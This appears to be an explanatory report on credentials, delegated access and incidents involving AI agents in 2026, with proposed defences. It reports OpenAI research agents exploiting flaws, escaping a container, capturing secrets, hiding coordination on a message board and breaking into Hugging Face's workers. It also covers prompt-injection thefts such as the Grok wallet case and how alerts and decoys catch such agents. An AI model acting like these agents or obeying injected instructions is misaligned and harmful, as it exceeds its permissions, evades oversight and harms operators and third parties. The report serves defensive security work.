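The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it use a person's login. The user may give it a password or run it on a laptop already logged in to their accounts. The agent can then do whatever the user can. *Back to the Future*, a post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that this makes it hard to hold anyone accountable, because the agent's actions look like the user's.

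Another way to issue credentials is to share one key among many agents. This keeps the agents' access separate from the user's, but gives every agent the same access. The key has to permit everything any of them needs, so if ten agents each work on a different repository, each agent can also open nine repositories it doesn't need.

NIST recommends giving each agent its own identity and delegating limited rights to it. The user logs in to an authorisation server, a service that issues tokens, and approves certain permissions. The server then issues a token for this agent to act on behalf of this user, and the agent never receives the password. If the system enforces every limit, the agent's rights are the overlap of three sets:

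agent's rights = what the user may do ∩ what the user delegated ∩ what the organisation lets agents do

Suppose a user can edit and delete 200 repositories and gives an agent full control of one, but the company doesn't let agents delete anything. The agent can only edit that one repository. If the user later changes teams and loses access to the repository, the agent loses access too.

| Arrangement | What the agent can reach | Whose name the log shows | How to cut off one agent |
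|---|---|---|---|
| User's login | Everything the user can reach | The user's | Change the user's login |
| Shared key | Everything that any of the agents needs | The key's | Revoke the key, which stops all of them |
| Own identity, delegated rights | The overlap of the three sets | The agent's and the user's | Revoke that agent's token |

Giving each agent a separate identity takes more work. A company that starts 1,000 short-lived agents a day has to create and retire 1,000 identities a day, which is practical only if software does it. If the company fails to retire some, it accumulates working credentials that nobody is watching.

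### The shared credential at OpenAI

Many research workloads shared a credential for downloading software from OpenAI's internal package service. The credential evidently allowed more than downloading, because in May 2026 agents used it to build their message board without exploiting any flaw.

On 26 June, agents found a flaw in an old part of the server's token system that let them use the shared credential to gain administrator rights. OpenAI reports that one agent then created a permanent user account and agents ran their own commands on the server until 4 July, when their heavy use made it unavailable. The next day, OpenAI took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By 6 July, it had removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the vulnerable functions.

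The flaw gave the agents administrator rights, and an agent with its own credential might have exploited it just as well. But because so many workloads shared a credential, any of them could try the attack, and the credential didn't show which one had. Removing the shared credential was sensible but didn't secure the server. OpenAI resumed its security tests on 7 July, and from 8 July agents used a different flaw in the same software to reach the internet.

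### Confused deputies and prompt injection

A confused deputy is a program that uses its access rights for someone who lacks them. Suppose an assistant can read and send a manager's email. A stranger sends the manager a message containing an instruction to forward last month's invoices, and the assistant follows it when summarising the inbox. The stranger has no access to the mailbox and hasn't stolen a credential, but the mail service accepts the request because the assistant is allowed to send email.

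Prompt injection can make an agent a confused deputy because a language model receives its user's instructions and other people's text as one stream of input. The harness can label other people's text as untrusted, and training can make the model less likely to obey instructions in it, but neither can guarantee that the model won't. Ordinary programs can be confused deputies too, but usually because of a specific, fixable programming mistake, whereas any text an agent reads could be used to attack it.

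SC Media describes a test of this weakness in *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*. The security company Zscaler had found a website with hidden instructions for visiting agents to pay a small licence fee in cryptocurrency. Zscaler gave 26 language models the tools to browse and pay, and four paid the fee. The test covered one attack in one setup, so the result is not a general failure rate. The attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none for the requested amount, so there is no evidence that a real user's agent paid the fee.

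Zscaler suspects that attackers chose fees of $1 to $5 to stay under agents' spending limits. Such limits help protect each owner but do less to deter an attacker, who would still make $30,000 by collecting $3 from each of 10,000 agents.

### The theft from Grok's wallet

A confused deputy caused a much larger loss in early May 2026. Bankrbot is an AI agent that carries out cryptocurrency transactions requested in posts on X. Its operator, Bankr, automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with the agent, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. Grok, the AI model that answers questions on X, had such a wallet.

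According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, an attacker publicly asked Grok to decode a disguised message. Grok's reply contained a payment instruction addressed to Bankrbot, which treated it as a request from the wallet's owner and sent the attacker 3 billion DRB tokens, worth roughly $155,000 to $200,000. A Bankr developer said that 80% of the funds were returned, which would leave $31,000 to $40,000 outstanding. The transfer is recorded on a public ledger, but the attacker's post is no longer available, so CryptoSlate reconstructed that part of the incident from other posts. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) gives a similar loss, but an AI system wrote the summary from news coverage, so it adds little independent support.

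Decoding a message is a normal task for a chatbot, and Bankrbot is designed to send money on the account owner's instruction. The payment went wrong because Bankrbot treated anything Grok posted as an order from the account owner. An earlier version of Bankrbot ignored Grok's posts to prevent this, but the developers lost that protection when they rewrote the agent. A list of approved recipients, enforced by ordinary software outside the model, would probably have blocked the payment even if Bankrbot had misread the post.

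Bankr added a stronger block after the theft. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* reports a second loss later in May of at least $170,000 from 14 wallets, which Bankr promised to repay. It attributes this loss, too, to the trust between Grok and Bankrbot. If that is right, the new block failed within about two weeks. But the evidence for this explanation is weak, because it comes from a reply in which Bankrbot, an AI agent, described its own failure.

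### How an issue-sorting agent exposed a publishing token

In the Cline case, prompt injection led to a stolen credential. The maintainers of Cline, an AI coding tool, used an agent to sort problem reports filed on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent reading it had broad privileges.

Khan, the security researcher who found the weakness, says in *Clinejection* that it lasted from 21 December 2025 to 9 February 2026. During that time, an attacker could have used the agent as a first step towards obtaining the credentials used to publish Cline's nightly test versions. The software registries gave these credentials the same rights as those for official releases, so an attacker who obtained them could have published official releases too.

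The maintainers fixed the weakness about half an hour after Khan made it public, according to the timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*. Eight days later, somebody used a stolen publishing token to release an unauthorised version of Cline. Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*, says the only difference from the real version was that it also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent. Fixing the weakness could not invalidate a token that had already leaked.

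The unauthorised version was available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads, so fewer machines may have been affected than its headline suggests. According to The Hacker News (2026), Cline saw no malicious behaviour. The harm was therefore probably small, but an attacker could have used the same token to publish malware.

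### Salesloft Drift and the access of connected services

Delegated access can also fail on a large scale when one company stores the tokens for many others. Salesloft's Drift is an AI chat agent for corporate websites. Customers connected it to other systems, such as the customer-records service Salesforce, by approving delegated tokens. They didn't have to share passwords with Drift, but a thief who got into Salesloft could take many customers' tokens at once.

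Intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole tokens for Salesforce and other services, according to MWE's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. They used the tokens mostly between 8 and 18 August to copy data from customers' Salesforce systems. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

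Google found that the thefts involved no vulnerability in Salesforce's platform (Krebs on Security, 2025). The tokens were valid, and they allowed exports far larger than a chatbot would need to record a conversation with one visitor. They also gave access to email as well as sales records. Wiz notes that on 9 August the intruders opened a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes through Drift's email connection.

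Paganini (2025), in *UNC6395 targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth token theft campaign*, reports that the intruders then searched the stolen data for more credentials, including keys for Amazon's cloud and tokens for the data service Snowflake. A customer could therefore have lost access to its cloud account because an employee had once put a key in a Salesforce record. Wiz advised customers to replace the credentials for every service connected to Drift.

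On 20 August, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would invalidate the old tokens, but it didn't say in the alert that anyone had stolen them. Google issued a public warning six days later. Customers who read the first alert as routine maintenance had little reason to check how the old tokens had been used.

The intruders used the tokens directly, so Drift's being an AI product made no difference. But agents are useful mainly because they connect to many services, and a company that runs them for its customers may hold a similar collection of tokens.

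### Narrow scope and short lifetime

One way to compare tokens is to multiply what each one opens by how long it works:

exposure = number of repositories × days of validity

Limiting a token to one repository instead of 200, and to 15 minutes instead of 90 days, reduces its exposure from 18,000 repository-days to about 0.01. This is a 1,728,000-fold reduction, the product of a 200-fold reduction in scope and an 8,640-fold reduction in lifetime.

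If the thief is fast, a token's scope matters more relative to its lifetime than these figures suggest. For example, a thief might get the token as soon as it is issued and copy one repository every 30 seconds.

| Token | Exposure in repository-days | Repositories the thief can copy |
|---|---|---|
| 200 repositories, 90 days | 18,000 | 200 |
| 1 repository, 90 days | 90 | 1 |
| 200 repositories, 15 minutes | About 2 | 30 |
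| 1 repository, 15 minutes | About 0.01 | 1 |

The 15-minute token for 200 repositories has a much lower exposure than the 90-day token for one, but this thief could use it to copy 30 times as many repositories. Lifetime matters more if the thief finds the token only weeks later or wants to watch a repository for changes. The formula also weights every repository equally, although one may contain test data and another the keys to the company's cloud.

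Narrow scope limits the harm from both theft and prompt injection, because neither a thief nor a tricked agent can use rights the credential doesn't grant. But the rights an agent needs can still be misused, such as the email assistant's rights to read and send messages in the earlier example. If the scope is too narrow, the agent may fail at its task and look for another way to do it. NIST warns that agents with strictly limited rights may still exploit vulnerabilities or use credentials they find.

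Short lifetimes also don't always limit an intruder's access. An agent on a long task has to keep requesting new tokens, and an intruder who controls its machine can request them too. If the intruder keeps renewing a 15-minute token for one repository over 90 days, the exposure is 90 repository-days, and only the token's narrow scope still limits it. Many services also issue a refresh token, a longer-lasting credential used to obtain new access tokens. The thieves in the Drift case took refresh tokens as well, so shorter-lived access tokens alone would not have stopped them.

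Expiry also does little to stop intruders who have the signing key, because they can create a new token whenever an old one expires. Some of OpenAI's agents had such a key in July.

### Tokens tied to a key, and programs without stored secrets

A service can make a stolen token useless by tying it to a private key that only the rightful holder has. In one method, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), the holder's software uses that key to sign a short statement for each request. The service checks that the signature matches the key named in the token and rejects requests from anyone who has copied only the token. The stolen Drift tokens would have been much less useful to the thieves if the customers' services had required this and Salesloft had kept the keys somewhere safer than the tokens.

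This does not help if the intruder can also use the private key, as an agent with full control of the machine often can. It also does not prevent confused deputy attacks, because the rightful holder signs the harmful request.

Workload identity lets a program authenticate without a stored secret. The platform that runs the program issues a signed statement of which program it is and where it is running, and the program exchanges this statement for a short-lived token each time it needs one. No permanent key has to be kept in a configuration file, where it could leak. SPIFFE is a widely used set of standards for identifying programs in this way.

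Cline adopted this approach after the unauthorised release. GitHub's build system now confirms the identity of the job that publishes new versions, so there is no longer a permanent publishing token that a thief could use eight days after stealing it. Workload identity establishes which program is requesting a token, but not whether an intruder controls that program. An attacker who could run code inside the publishing job could therefore still obtain a valid token while the job ran, much as the agents at Hugging Face did on its worker machines.

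### Brokers that keep the credential from the agent

A broker is a separate program that keeps a credential and makes requests for the agent. When the agent needs to open a particular repository, for example, it sends a request to the broker. The broker checks the request against its rules, adds the credential, sends the request to the service and returns only the result. Because the credential never becomes part of the model's input, the agent can't copy it into a log or share it on a message board.

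Project Navi, a small company, proposed a design of this kind in a comment to NIST. The design puts the untrusted agent, the broker and the program with the powerful rights in separate containers, and grants the agent each permission for a limited time. The proposal is not evidence of how well brokers work in practice.

A broker prevents the agent from losing the credential, but the agent can still misuse the access. If the rules let the agent send any email, the broker will send one that the agent requests because of a prompt injection. The rules therefore have to be specific, such as allowing payments only to listed recipients and up to a fixed amount. The broker must also remove credentials from the results it returns. The credentials that OpenAI says its agents captured include some that a service repeated in its response.

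A broker also concentrates risk, because it may hold the credentials of every agent that uses it. OpenAI's package service was a similar intermediary for downloads, and after agents broke into it, they could use it to reach systems they couldn't access directly. A broker should do as little as possible, since each extra function may contain a flaw.

### Approval by a person or another model

Human approval can catch a harmful request that every credential check would allow. The person may notice that a payment is going to a stranger or that deleting files has nothing to do with the task. This works best for rare and serious actions. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and one request in a thousand is harmful, the user will see a harmful one about every five days. NIST calls the likely result consent fatigue, in which people click "allow" without reading so that work can continue.

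Approving a whole plan in advance reduces interruptions. For example, a user might allow an agent to read three folders and write one report, and be asked again only if the agent tries to do something else. But the user may not foresee what a broad step in the plan will involve.

A second model can review an agent's permission requests so that the user sees fewer of them. In the auto-review mode of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, this reviewer examines actions that need extra permissions and either blocks them or asks the user. In OpenAI's tests on records of the Hugging Face incident, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. The experiments are preliminary, and OpenAI doesn't give a false-alarm rate. The reviewer also reads any text included in the agent's actions, so an attacker could try to trick both models.

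### Standards in late 2026

NIST began work on this problem in February 2026 with a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. NIST invited comments until 2 April on how to identify agents, control and record what they do, and limit prompt injection. It received more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*) and has published a summary of them but no guideline. On its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (which now uses SI for "super intelligence"), NIST still asks whether a demonstration project would be the best next step.

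Developers don't have to wait for NIST, because many of the parts already exist. NIST's post lists several, developed mainly through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, and the OpenID Foundation.

| Specification | What it does | State |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | Delegates access without sharing a password | Finished |
| DPoP | Ties a token to its holder's key | Finished |
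| Rich Authorization Requests | Describes a permission in detail, such as one payment of a fixed amount | Finished |
| WIMSE | Identifies programs across different systems | Emerging |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | Lets a company's login system vouch for a user to another service | Emerging |
| Transaction Tokens | Carry the details of the original request from service to service | In development |
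| AuthZEN | Lets a service ask a separate policy system whether to allow an action | Specification available |

The Model Context Protocol, which connects models to servers that offer tools or data, has more direct rules for agents. The protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the 28 July revision, requires servers that follow it to accept only tokens issued for them and forbids them to pass on any others. Without these rules, a malicious server could collect a token and use it at a second server, or a careless one could accept a token that a user had approved for something else. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) presents the revision as a response to confused-deputy failures.

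Tying tokens to one server predates this revision, though, as Gupta points out in *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook*. The new version mainly adds checks on who issued a login response. The Agentic AI Foundation says the revision also reinforces the rule that a client must not reuse its credentials with a different issuer.

The rules leave some large gaps. Authorisation is optional, so a server can follow the protocol and still require no login. Servers that run on the user's own computer take their credentials from the environment instead, where the agent's other tools may be able to read them. Tokens are tied to the server that accepts them but not to the client that holds them, so a thief can use a stolen token at that server. Even tying a token to one server works only if the authorisation server supports it.

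The protocol also advises clients to start with few permissions and ask for more when a server refuses a request. The client then asks for its earlier permissions together with the new ones, so that it doesn't lose any. Over a long session, the agent's token can therefore accumulate far more permissions than its current step needs. The user may also see another approval screen each time the client asks for more.

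Companies can now avoid many of those screens. *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (Raj, 2026) describes an addition from June that lets a company's login system grant employees access to every approved server. Administrators can then set one policy and withdraw access in one place, but employees may no longer see which services an agent can reach.

### Chains of agents

The standards are least settled where one agent passes work to another. Suppose a user asks an AI travel agent to arrange a trip. The travel agent asks a booking agent at another company to reserve a hotel, and the booking agent asks a payment agent to pay.

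If each agent passed on the user's token, the payment agent would receive all the access the user had delegated, including to the calendar. If each agent used only its own rights, the payment agent could verify that the booking agent had requested a payment, but not whether the user had. An instruction hidden on a hotel's web page could then trigger a payment, much as Grok's post did.

A better method is to exchange the token at each step for a narrower one that identifies the user, the agents involved and the purpose. Transaction Tokens are meant to carry this information. If no exchange adds rights, the last agent can never have more than the user delegated. But all the companies have to trust each other's tokens and agree on what the permissions mean, which is much harder than enforcing a rule inside one company.

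Withdrawing access from a chain of agents can also take longer than the lifetime of a single token. Suppose each token lasts 15 minutes and the services don't check for revocation. The user withdraws the travel agent's access just after it has received a new token. The travel agent can exchange that token for another just before it expires, and the booking agent can do the same, so the payment agent may still have a working token almost 45 minutes after the user withdrew access. The issuers can reduce this delay to 15 minutes by never letting a new token outlast the one it came from.

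Even a perfect record of the chain would not show that the user wanted the payment. A booking agent with permission to spend $300 on a hotel might read a malicious page and book the wrong one. Every token would be valid, and no agent would have exceeded its permissions. A more detailed permission could name the hotel, but then the user would have to choose it before the agent started searching.

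## Isolation, detection and response on hosting platforms

Narrow permissions limit what an intruder can do with a stolen credential. A hosting platform needs more protection because it has to open strangers' files, and some will exploit unknown flaws. Hugging Face has closed the flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited in July, but the next malicious dataset will probably exploit a different one. A platform should therefore expect to lose control of a worker eventually. It can prepare by keeping little on the worker that an intruder could steal and by making sure that somebody notices a break-in quickly.

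### A worker the platform can afford to lose

Each upload should get its own isolated machine, which the platform destroys when the job ends. This is normally a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel (the core of the operating system). Containers start faster, but they share the kernel of the machine they run on, so a kernel flaw can let a program escape. On 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents in its research environment used a publicly known kernel flaw to escape a container and take over the machine it ran on. The next day the company required every workload in that environment to run in a small virtual machine.

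A machine that handles only one upload also gives an intruder little time. The control program that agents installed on Hugging Face's workers fetched instructions every five seconds, so it could fetch them about 12 times in a job limited to one minute. If each machine takes one second to start, 100,000 uploads a day would add about 28 machine-hours daily, which a large platform can afford. Large datasets take longer than a minute to process, though, so an attacker can get more time by uploading one.

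The isolated machine should hold no standing secrets, meaning credentials that keep working after the job ends. In *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, Hatagale particularly warns against environment variables, because every program that the worker starts inherits them. A separate program can fetch the upload, pass it to the isolated machine and write the result to the database, so that only this program needs credentials. It should accept only simple results, such as a table of limited size, because an attacker may have shaped them.

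A node gets its temporary cloud credentials from a service. Hatagale observes that other programs can often reach this service because nobody decided they shouldn't. In July, agents first tried to make Hugging Face's dataset software contact the service, but the software's list of permitted addresses stopped them. Once they could run their own code on a worker, the list no longer applied, because their code didn't use the dataset software. The network therefore has to block every program on the worker from reaching the service. noze reports that Hugging Face did this across the whole cluster only after the intrusion.

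The network should also limit outbound traffic to a few named destinations. Blocking sites with a bad reputation would have achieved little in July, because the agents passed instructions and results through ordinary public services. Even a short list can allow too much: the workers needed to reach Hugging Face's own platform, and the agents used public datasets there as a control channel. If a separate program carries files in and out, the isolated machine needs no network connection.

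Kubernetes can check each new pod against a set of rules before starting it, a step called admission control. A rule can refuse any pod that asks for full rights over a machine or access to its disk. According to Hatagale, Hugging Face had no such rule when agents created the pod that gave them control of a node. Some storage and monitoring programs need this access, so administrators have to list them as exceptions and closely guard the accounts those programs use.

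| Measure | Link it would have cut in July | What it would have left open |
|---|---|---|
| One upload per isolated machine | Lasting control of 41 workers | A short run of the attacker's code with each new upload |
| No standing secrets | Theft of production credentials through a preview | The flaw that let agents run commands |
| No access to the cloud's credential service | Posing as a node to request other programs' tokens | The worker's own service-account token |
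| A short list of egress destinations | Control through outside services | Control through Hugging Face's own datasets |
| Refusal of privileged jobs | Full control of a node and the spread to eleven | Reading secrets with a token that already had permission |

The gap in the last row was important because the agent that took the access-management secret did so with a worker's service-account token and didn't need a privileged pod. A worker that only converts files has no reason to contact the cluster's API server, so the platform can run it without such a token.

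None of these measures protects a key that the intruder has already copied. The agents joined Hugging Face's VPN from their outside base, and no limit on the workers could prevent that. For signing keys, Hatagale recommends a device or service that signs on request but never releases the key. An intruder with access to the company's systems could still request signatures, but would lose that ability when the company shut them out.

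### What the two companies changed

In its disclosure of 16 July, Hugging Face said it had rebuilt the compromised machines, tightened its admission rules and begun replacing credentials beyond those it knew the intruder had taken. The agents had got in on a Saturday, and the company also changed its alerts so that a serious one pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 package-service repositories that the agents had used for messages. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the intrusion. Four days later it shut down another version from the same model family, which it had overlooked.

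OpenAI also plans two separate layers of network limits around its high-risk workloads. If each layer fails one time in ten and the failures are independent, both fail one time in a hundred. A credential that opens both layers removes most of that benefit. On 19 July, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's store, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, so an intruder might have been able to disable that tool as well.

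OpenAI now also uses models to monitor its agents' reasoning and actions during training and testing. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. Responders who receive a serious alert are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company made that estimate after studying the incident in detail, so it is weak evidence of how well the system would detect a future breach.

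IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the state's allegation that in a later incident, on 20 September, an agent left its sandbox during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours until people intervened. If this is true, OpenAI had become better at noticing such behaviour than at stopping it. In August, it had said that a system for ending tests automatically was unfinished.

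Outsiders can verify very little of this. A Hugging Face user can't see whether a worker can reach the cloud's credential service, and trying to find out without permission would be an attack. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* analyses the files that agents left in public repositories. Those files can confirm weaknesses that existed in July, but not whether anyone has since fixed them. An outside tester with permission to attack a copy of the worker could check each measure in the table directly.

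### Five actions a minute

Hugging Face reconstructed 7,677 actions for 11 July, the busiest day, an average of about 5.3 a minute over 24 hours.

| Time until somebody intervenes | Actions at that pace |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 27 |
| 30 minutes | 160 |
| 12 hours | 3,800 |

Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that most of the campaign's actions failed. Hatagale counts only 56 that took data out, about 0.3% of the total. A few actions matter far more than the rest, so the average of less than one such action per half hour is misleading. Production credentials were on the agents' message board 26 minutes after a worker first disclosed them, and an agent ran its first command on a worker about 11.5 hours after the disclosure. A response after half an hour would have come too late to keep the credentials secret but well before that command, while a response after 12 hours would have come after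 both.

The number of actions also affects how easily defenders can spot an attack. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes extracts from the company's timeline, in which it explains that thousands of failed attempts hid the successful path. But every attempt is another chance to raise an alarm. If one action in a thousand triggers an alert, and the actions are independent, the chance of at least one alert is 15% after 160 actions and 98% after 3,800.

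Ordinary activity also triggers alerts. A platform that records ten million harmless events a day, with a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, gets 100 false alerts daily. Hatagale suggests replaying the July actions against a company's own defences and recording which action first triggers each control. The company should also check whether a normal dataset conversion triggers the same control.

### Alerts on identity use and decoy credentials

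An intruder with a valid credential may run no malicious program, so defenders need to watch how programs use their identities. Elastic, which sells detection software, lists warning signs such as a credential appearing at a new address, a worker requesting tokens for other accounts, or an account reading many secrets quickly. Repeated refusals are another sign. The July agents requested other programs' tokens, read secrets in bulk and had requests refused.

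Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, told Fortune that every destructive request the agents sent to the cloud used a test mode, which checks a request without carrying it out. This spared Hugging Face some damage. Such test requests would also be a good trigger for an alert, since a program that converts datasets has no reason to test whether it can destroy anything. A service can detect forged tokens by checking each token it receives against the issuer's records and raising an alarm if the issuer never created it.

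Elastic also describes habits that suggest an agent is at work, such as repeating an action that has already succeeded or following a skilful step with a malformed command. It recommends using these habits only as supporting evidence. A person can make the same mistakes, and a better agent would make fewer.

OpenAI found the activity in its own systems through an alert on identity use. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, its monitoring tool reported unusual requests by accounts linked to the package service. The alert was accurate, but people had to act on it to stop the activity, and OpenAI began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read the 956 secrets and created another administrator account.

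A decoy credential produces an alert that is easier to interpret. The defender creates a token that grants no access, puts it where an intruder might look, and has the issuer report any attempt to use it. No legitimate program needs the decoy, so almost any use deserves attention.

Decoy credentials are well suited to catching agents because agents tend to test whatever credentials they find. If Hugging Face had added four decoys to the secret that held 136 keys, an intruder trying 30 of the 140 at random would have had a 62% chance of using at least one. An intruder trying all of them would have set off an alarm. A decoy in the worker's environment might have raised an alarm on the Saturday morning, when agents began testing the credentials they had found there.

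Careful intruders can avoid a decoy if its name or permissions look odd, and only copying a file doesn't trigger the decoy. Secret scanners can also cause false alarms, because many check with the issuer whether a key works. OpenAI says it is adding "deception-based tripwires" to its research environment but doesn't describe them.

### Sorting alerts with a language model

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts and link those that may be related. The company says this system alerted it to the July intrusion. Commentators disagree about how well it worked. According to noze, several security tools detected something, but nobody combined their signals during the attack. Hatagale says the system did combine them but failed to mark the result as urgent or page the on-call team.

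Hatagale's version fits better with Hugging Face's statement that correlated signals revealed the compromise, and with its decision to change how it pages responders. In either version, the alert didn't get enough priority. According to Dubach, Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, two days after they entered its production systems.

Elastic sells a similar system and demonstrated it on a replay of the July attack with mock data. The demonstration shows how the product presents such an attack, but not how often it would miss one or raise a false alarm. A model that reads logs is also vulnerable to prompt injection, because attackers control some of the text. The safest arrangement lets the model raise an alert's priority but uses fixed rules for the most serious events, so that text in a log cannot suppress those alerts.

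### The models that refused the logs

After the intrusion, Hugging Face needed to work out what more than 17,000 recorded actions had done. It first sent the logs to commercial models, but their safeguards blocked many of the requests for containing real attack commands. noze and Hatagale both name the models as Claude Opus and Claude Fable. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company.

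The agents had compressed and scrambled much of their data, so a plain search of the logs found only about a quarter of the credentials that Hugging Face eventually recovered. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to work out the encoding, with a key that the agents had left in their own logs. A company that replaced only the credentials it could read directly would have left the rest working. Hugging Face estimates that its AI analysis took hours instead of days.

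Providers could offer trusted access, in which they vet security teams in advance and let them submit material that the model would otherwise refuse. The argument for this is strongest during an attack, when refusals delay defenders. OpenAI had switched off its safeguards for the agents, so only the victim faced refusals. Trusted access would also help small companies, which may lack the hardware or staff to run a large model themselves.

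The argument for keeping the refusals is that an attacker can send the same request as an investigator. The GTG-1002 group and the person who attacked Mexican government agencies both claimed to be doing authorised security work. Vetting bases the decision on the account instead of the request, but intruders steal accounts. A leaked key to a trusted account would give them a capable model with fewer restrictions.

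A provider can reduce that risk by requiring strong login, limiting access to the length of an investigation and still refusing to write new attacks. That last limit won't be perfect, because explaining how an exploit works can help somebody improve it. Narrow access for vetted teams still seems better than refusing everyone, since attackers can already use open-weight models with no provider watching. Hugging Face doesn't want safeguards removed from hosted models, and advises companies to prepare a model they can run themselves. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also warns against assuming that response tools will work on real attack material. A company can test this beforehand by running its chosen model on the logs of an old attack.

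### How the companies discovered they had the same incident

OpenAI had several earlier warnings. On 26 May, 46 days before the agents got into Hugging Face's workers, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

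On 5 July, responders found that agents had administrator control of the package service. But the incident response leaders didn't yet understand how important the message board was, and tests resumed two days later.

OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. On 27 June, however, the responders had already identified the test as the cause and decided to let it run, so better detection alone would not have helped. OpenAI is now writing rules that treat certain behaviour as a reason to escalate, such as unauthorised coordination between agents, which would leave less to the judgement of whoever is on call.

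Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, based on a conference talk, but OpenAI's later written report gives 17 July. The written report is probably more reliable.

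When OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, the company saw no connection to the incident at Hugging Face. The next day it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials from the agents' outside storage account and learned that two of them had already stopped working. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account. Together, these details made the connection fairly certain. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

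Each company had part of the evidence for several days. A victim can shorten such a delay by publishing the server names and accounts it finds, because the operator of the agents may recognise them. But investigators may still be extracting these details when they first announce the incident, and publishing them too soon can warn a deliberate attacker.

### How soon other victims were told

Hugging Face told its users about the intrusion five days after it began, and learned who was responsible four days after that. In the Drift case, Google issued its public warning 18 days after the main use of the stolen tokens began. Gambit Security published its findings on the Mexican breach about two months after it began. Anthropic disclosed its January incident on 9 September, more than seven months later. Some victims may have heard privately before these public statements.

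The longest delay involved Anthropic's January incident, which the company didn't find until August and then announced within about six weeks. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found evidence that its agents were involved. None of the three organisations in Anthropic's July report had noticed the intrusion, so they depended on Anthropic to search its own records and tell them.

The public record may also omit many incidents. California alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 cases in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators about more than 80. IBTimes UK points out that this doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks.

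### Duties to report

Several laws in force in 2026 require companies to report some incidents, but they don't fit this kind of intrusion well. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that learns of a personal data breach must notify its regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. A theft of source code or test solutions doesn't trigger these duties unless it also exposes personal data.

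The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines serious incidents mainly by their results, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. It is unclear how far this duty extends to a research model that its provider never released.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act gives developers 15 days after discovery to report a critical safety incident to a state office. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls can also count, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The intrusion at Hugging Face doesn't clearly meet either set of conditions.

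Under both AI laws, the report goes to a public authority, not to the owner of the system that the agent entered. California's deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so it would not have shortened the seven months before Anthropic found its January case. Requiring developers to search test records regularly and tell affected owners directly would deal with both problems.

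### Investigations and lawsuits

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Schneier asks why prosecutors haven't charged OpenAI under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compares the case with the Morris worm of 1988, an experiment that also spread beyond its author's control. A reader replied that prosecutors could prove intent in the Morris case, but OpenAI's conduct looks more like recklessness, which the law wasn't written to cover.

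Regulators have relied on consumer law instead. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to SecurityWeek's *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (30 September 2026). In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy* reports. The FTC asked for marketing materials and privacy policies as well as documents on the security incidents, so it may be comparing the companies' safety promises with what happened. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI a day earlier under consumer protection laws.

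California filed its own lawsuit on 16 November against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. It accuses them of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms the community at large. No court had tested these claims when IBTimes UK reported them.

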